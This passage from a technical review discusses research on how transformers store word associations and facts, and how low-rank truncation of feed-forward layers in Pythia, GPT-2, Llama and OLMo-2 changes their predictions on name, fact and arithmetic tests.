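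Chen, Bruna and Bietti also study where a one-layer transformer can store facts. Each prompt contains a subject and a relation, such as a country and "capital", among irrelevant tokens. They prove that the model can answer perfectly if either its attention layer or its feed-forward layer has enough parameters for the number of facts. In both cases, the attention layer must be large enough to pick out the relevant tokens. In an experiment with 32 subjects and 32 relations, more attention parameters could make up for fewer feed-forward parameters.

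Lack of space in the attention layer therefore does not force associations into feed-forward layers, so the case for the division of labour has to rest on the speed of learning, as in Theorem 1. Chen and colleagues have some direct evidence that feed-forward layers help models learn associations faster. They trained models of equal total size for 100 steps, and those with more of their parameters in feed-forward layers learned the Shakespeare bigrams better.

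Nichani and colleagues also found that attention can learn simple associations first. Their simplified attention-only model learned to answer from the relation alone before it learned to use the subject, so at first it would answer a question about the capital of France with a random capital.

Theorem 2 assumes infinite data, so it does not show how many training examples the model needs. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) analyse three gradient steps with random encodings and a finite training set. The model must find one marked token in a sequence and recall its label. Learning gets easier with more data and wider vectors, and harder with longer sequences and larger vocabularies. For an attention-only model whose sequence length L exceeds the vector width d, one of their sufficient conditions requires the number of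 examples to grow like the vocabulary size times L^1.5/d². Their task has no generic token, so it does not test whether attention still learns to avoid one with finite data and random encodings.

### Trainable encodings and output weights

The theorems also keep the token encodings and output vectors fixed, which rules out two other places where a model could store associations.

One place where associations are stored is the output matrix. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) analyses attention-only transformers whose output matrix is trained on natural text. Early in training, after s steps with learning rate η, this matrix is approximately sη times a table of bigram statistics. The value matrices grow more slowly, in proportion to η², and the key-query matrices more slowly still, in proportion to η⁴. In a three-layer model trained on children's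 stories, the cosine similarity between predicted and learned weights was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data.

The order agrees with Theorems 1 and 2, but here the output matrix stores the bigrams. Like F in Theorem 1, this matrix receives the last token's encoding directly. The two results suggest that simple associations go first to whichever trainable matrix has the most direct access to the last token, even if that matrix is not in a feed-forward layer.

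Im and colleagues also compared their predictions with Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward layers. Early in training, the relationships between its token vectors closely matched the predicted ones. Leaving out a layer's feed-forward output made little difference to this match, except in the first layer. Im and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward layers may do much the same as the value matrices in their theory. If so, the division of labour between feed-forward and attention layers would be less clear at that stage.

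The second place associations can be stored is the token encodings. In an associative memory, the score of a pair u, v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where the encodings Φ can be arbitrary and W stores the pairs. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe a different kind of memory, in which the score is Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v) and the learned encodings contain the associations.

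Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers to memorise the links of a large graph, along with the full paths from its centre to some of its endpoints. The models could then produce the paths to other endpoints, for which they had seen only the separate links. This would be very hard to learn by looking up one link after another, but it is much easier if the encodings reflect distances in the graph. They leave open how the two kinds of memory compete during training.

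## Tests on Pythia and other pretrained models

The theorems concern models far simpler than those people use. To test whether ordinary language models behave similarly, Chen and colleagues truncated a feed-forward matrix in each of four models: Pythia, GPT-2 Small, Phi-3 and Llama 3.1.

Pythia suits the question because checkpoints from throughout its training are public. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released them in *Pythia*, for models of many sizes trained on the same text in the same order. A researcher can give each checkpoint the same prompt and see when the model starts to predict "the" and when it starts to predict "Mary".

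### The order of learning

The main test is indirect object identification (IOI). Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", with random names, and tracked the average probabilities that Pythia-1B gave to the right name, the other name and "the".

At the start of training, all words are about equally likely. From about step 10 to step 1,000, the model consistently predicts "the" and hardly distinguishes between the two names. The right name's probability begins to rise after step 500, and after about step 2,000 it is higher than that of both the other name and "the". *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) lists the early checkpoints as steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, so "about step 10" means around steps 8 to 16. Training runs to step 143,000, so the model learns both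 predictions very early.

In a second test, Chen, Bruna and Bietti prompted three sizes of Pythia with 30 single prepositions, such as "to" and "under", and 40 unfinished sentences that end in a preposition. In all three models, "the" became one of the top predictions at around training step 10.

These results agree with those from the small transformers, which also predicted the generic token before they could copy. In both cases, the model may have learned a pair such as "to the", or it may favour "the" after every word. Prompts ending in a word that "the" rarely follows, such as "very", would distinguish these explanations. The timing also does not show which layers make the prediction, so Chen and colleagues used truncation to investigate this.

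### What truncation changes

At 14,000 steps, Pythia-1B already gives the right name 2.3 times the probability of "the" on average in the IOI test, and low-rank truncation of one feed-forward matrix raises the ratio to 12.3. This ratio leaves out the wrong name. The hard part of the task is choosing Mary over John, and an edit that only suppressed "the" would raise the ratio without improving that choice.

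For the prompt "Madrid is located in", Chen and colleagues give the probabilities of the five most likely next words. The last column of the table is not from the paper. It gives the calculated probabilities of the other words if truncation only lowered the probabilities of "the" and "a" and divided the freed probability proportionally among the rest.

| Next word | Full model | After truncation | If truncation only lowered "the" and "a" |
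|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 | 0.178 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.052 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

The ratio of the probability of "Spain" to that of "the" rises from 0.16 to 11.3, about 70-fold. Most of the increase comes from "the", whose probability falls by a factor of 18, while that of "Spain" rises by a factor of almost 4. Still, "Spain" gains clearly more than its proportional share, unlike "southern" and "northern". Truncation therefore did more than suppress generic words, at least for this prompt.

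It is less clear whether the full model was making a mistake. It continued the prompt with "the north of Spain", which names the right country but the wrong part of it, and "the centre of Spain" would have been correct. We can't tell from the probability of the next word whether an answer that begins with "the" will be right or wrong. Chen and colleagues also note that the full model answers "Spain" when the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of". They object that longer prompts take more computation, which is true, but the example shows that the model could produce the fact without any change to its weights.

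The effect also appears with other prompts and models. On 20 further facts, truncation lowered the probability of "the" relative to the right answer in Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 2.8B. Some of these prompts have several correct answers. For example, the target for "The Andes Mountains extend through" is "Chile", though "Peru" would be just as correct. In the IOI test, truncation also lowered the probability of "the" in the fully trained 410M and 1B models, while the probability of the right name stayed high.

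GPT-2 Small's four most likely continuations of the Mary and John sentence are "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". Truncating the feed-forward input matrix in layer 9, 10 or 11 made "them" and "the" less likely. Chen and colleagues changed the usual wording from "the store" to "a store", so the model could not have copied either word from the prompt.

### How much of the matrix remains

Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer, matrix and ρ for each model and test. In every Pythia model they chose the input matrix of a feed-forward layer. The number of directions left is ρ times the width of the model's vectors, rounded down. Pythia-1B's vectors have 2,048 entries, so ρ = 0.008 leaves 16 directions.

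| Model | Test | Layer | ρ | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22 of 24 | 0.02 | 20 of 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B | IOI | 11 of 16 | 0.008 | 16 of 2,048 |
| Pythia-1B | facts | 16 of 16 | 0.0125 | 25 of 2,048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | facts | 24 of 24 | 0.025 | 51 of 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B | facts | 32 of 32 | 0.04 | 102 of 2,560 |

Keeping only 16 directions is close to deleting the matrix. A feed-forward layer gets all its information about the current position through its input matrix, so it now gets 16 numbers instead of 2,048. If no directions were left, it would add the same vector at every position in any text. The 16 are the strongest directions and may matter more than one would expect from so few, so a comparison with ρ = 0 would be useful.

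The Pythia results therefore resemble the experiment in which removing a whole feed-forward layer revealed the copied answer. They support the claim that the layer as a whole favours "the", but provide little evidence about whether the generic association has a weak direction of its own, as in Theorem 3. GPT-2 Small provides more evidence on this, because "the" and "them" became less likely at values of ρ up to 0.8, where truncation removes only the weakest fifth of the directions. However, that result comes from a single sentence.

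The tests also do not compare feed-forward layers with attention. Chen and colleagues do not report how the prediction of "the" changes when they truncate an attention matrix in the same Pythia model. So we can conclude that a feed-forward layer contributes to that prediction, but not that it contributes more than attention does.

The search over settings is another reason for caution. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, Chen and colleagues do not report choosing the settings on one set of examples and measuring the results on another. The best of many settings will usually look better on the examples used to choose it than on new ones. A change from 2.3 to 12.3 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but small gains are harder to trust.

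A single reported figure can be a poor guide to how much truncation helps, because the gain can depend heavily on how the settings are chosen. In *Compress to Impress* (2025), Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, including Sharma, looked for a faster version of LASER. On a test of reasoning about beliefs, the original search had raised GPT-J's accuracy by only 1.2 points. When they chose among the same settings using 100 random examples instead of the first fifth of the dataset, the gain was 25.5 points, to 62.6 percent. They suggest that the original search chose poorly because it relied on the first fifth of a small, noisy dataset.

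### School mathematics

IOI and one-word facts are very simple tasks, so Chen and colleagues also tried GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used Microsoft's Phi-3 and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the base model and one fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt began with one to eight problems with worked solutions. This time they truncated the output matrix of a late feed-forward layer, with ρ = 0.02. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after truncation.

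| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 72.2 → 74.4 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 50.0 → 50.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 75.6 | 78.5 → 77.7 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

All three models gain accuracy with one or two examples and lose it with four or eight (eight is the standard number), and no model's best score improves. The only large gain is Phi-3's 10 points with one example. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the Llama gains amount to between 9 and 18 more correct answers, and the search for settings could account for some of these.

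Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation may help the models reason from the context by removing spurious associations. But the solved examples also show a model how to lay out its working and where to put the final number. If truncation made Phi-3 more likely to follow that format, its score would rise most with one example and hardly at all with eight, when the format is already obvious. The table shows this pattern, but the same pattern could arise if eight examples are enough to outweigh the generic associations, and neither explanation accounts for the losses.

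Sreeram and colleagues favour the format explanation for truncation in general. They found that 100 examples were usually enough to choose good settings, and argue that this is because truncation adapts a model to a dataset's phrasing and answer style, which repeat across examples. This evidence is indirect, since choosing among about 500 settings may not take many examples even if this explanation is wrong, and they did not test GSM8K. One could test the explanation more directly by counting how many of Phi-3's extra correct answers had the right working but the wrong format before truncation.

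Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, made a different kind of edit to three late feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 percent. In one problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic evidently depends on something in the late feed-forward layers, which may be why the Llama models lose accuracy once they have enough examples.

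### Is recalling a fact in-context reasoning?

The Madrid test supports Chen and colleagues' claim only if recalling that Madrid is in Spain counts as in-context reasoning. But "Spain" is not in the prompt, so the model must have stored the link between Madrid and Spain in its weights.

Other researchers have located such links in feed-forward layers, where Chen and colleagues place the prediction of "the". Sharma and colleagues describe the evidence as conflicting. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts to particular feed-forward layers and changed the facts by editing those layers. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change the same facts by editing many different layers.

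As Chen and colleagues reply, the model must still combine the subject with the relation, which is a good reason to distinguish facts from word pairs. Attention must bring "Madrid" to the last position, but this does not show that attention also supplies "Spain". The truncation affected only the last of Pythia-1B's 16 feed-forward layers, so the other 15 could still have held the fact. In the Madrid test, two stored associations may well compete, one of which needs more of the prompt than the other.

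Merullo and colleagues tested the two kinds of task separately. Like LASER, their method keeps only some pieces of a feed-forward matrix, but it ranks them by curvature instead of singular value. They estimate how sharply the model's loss curves as the weights change along each piece, averaged over a large sample of text. This average is high for pieces that many different inputs use and low for pieces that matter only for a few memorised passages, because most text never uses those. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60 percent of the total.

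The table shows how much of its original accuracy OLMo-2 7B kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent. When the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page, it fell only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent.

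These results partly support Chen and colleagues. A model can lose a large part of its late feed-forward weights and still use what is in the prompt, but its recall from memory suffers much more. This counts against putting "Spain" in the same category as "Mary". The IOI test, where the answer is in the prompt, is therefore better evidence for the division of labour than the Madrid test. Merullo and colleagues edited only feed-forward layers, so their results can't show whether the same facts also depend on attention weights.

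### What truncation throws away

The two kinds of edit also had opposite effects on rare facts. Sharma and colleagues truncated GPT-J and saw the largest gains on facts that seldom appear in its training data. When Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2, accuracy changed little on common relations such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent on the chief executives of companies.

The two studies used different models, ranked the pieces differently and had different goals. Sharma and colleagues looked for settings that improved answers to factual questions, while Merullo and colleagues looked for ones that stopped the model from reciting its training text. A late feed-forward layer probably holds generic words, rare facts and memorised passages together, and different cuts remove them in different proportions. A setting chosen because it helps on one test is therefore weak evidence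 about what the layer mainly stores.

Merullo and colleagues also tried ordinary low-rank truncation on OLMo-2. They warn that it can produce odd text, such as sentences missing function words like "the" and "of", though they saw only two examples of odd text in their samples. We would expect missing function words if truncation lowers the probability of "the" everywhere, including where it belongs. Chen and colleagues tested only prompts for which they had a better answer than "the" in mind.

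Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, object more generally to treating the weak directions as noise. They compared the singular values of trained matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with those of random matrices. Differences between the two probably reflect structure learned in training. In several feed-forward matrices, they found such differences among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, and removing the small ones raised perplexity. The damage was greater after fine-tuning for a particular task, so Staats and colleagues warn against pruning fine-tuned models. Chen and colleagues' results support this only weakly, since with eight examples the instruction-tuned Llama lost 2.7 points and the base model lost 2.2.

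Staats and colleagues also followed a middle layer of Pythia-410M through training. After 1,000 steps, the strongest directions of its matrices already lined up with the main patterns in the layer's inputs, but the weakest directions of its feed-forward matrices did so only much later. This casts some doubt on the idea that truncation removes an association the model learned by step 10, because one would expect what the model learns first to be in the strong directions, which truncation keeps.

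The conflict is not decisive, because truncation also removes directions of moderate strength, and training may move an association from one direction to another. Chen and colleagues saw truncation help on the IOI test only after about step 2,000, when the model had begun to predict the right name. Before then, the model had no right answer for truncation to reveal, so the name's probability can't show where "the" was stored. Truncating the checkpoints between steps 10 and 1,000 and measuring only the probability of "the" would show whether the early association is in the directions that LASER later discards.
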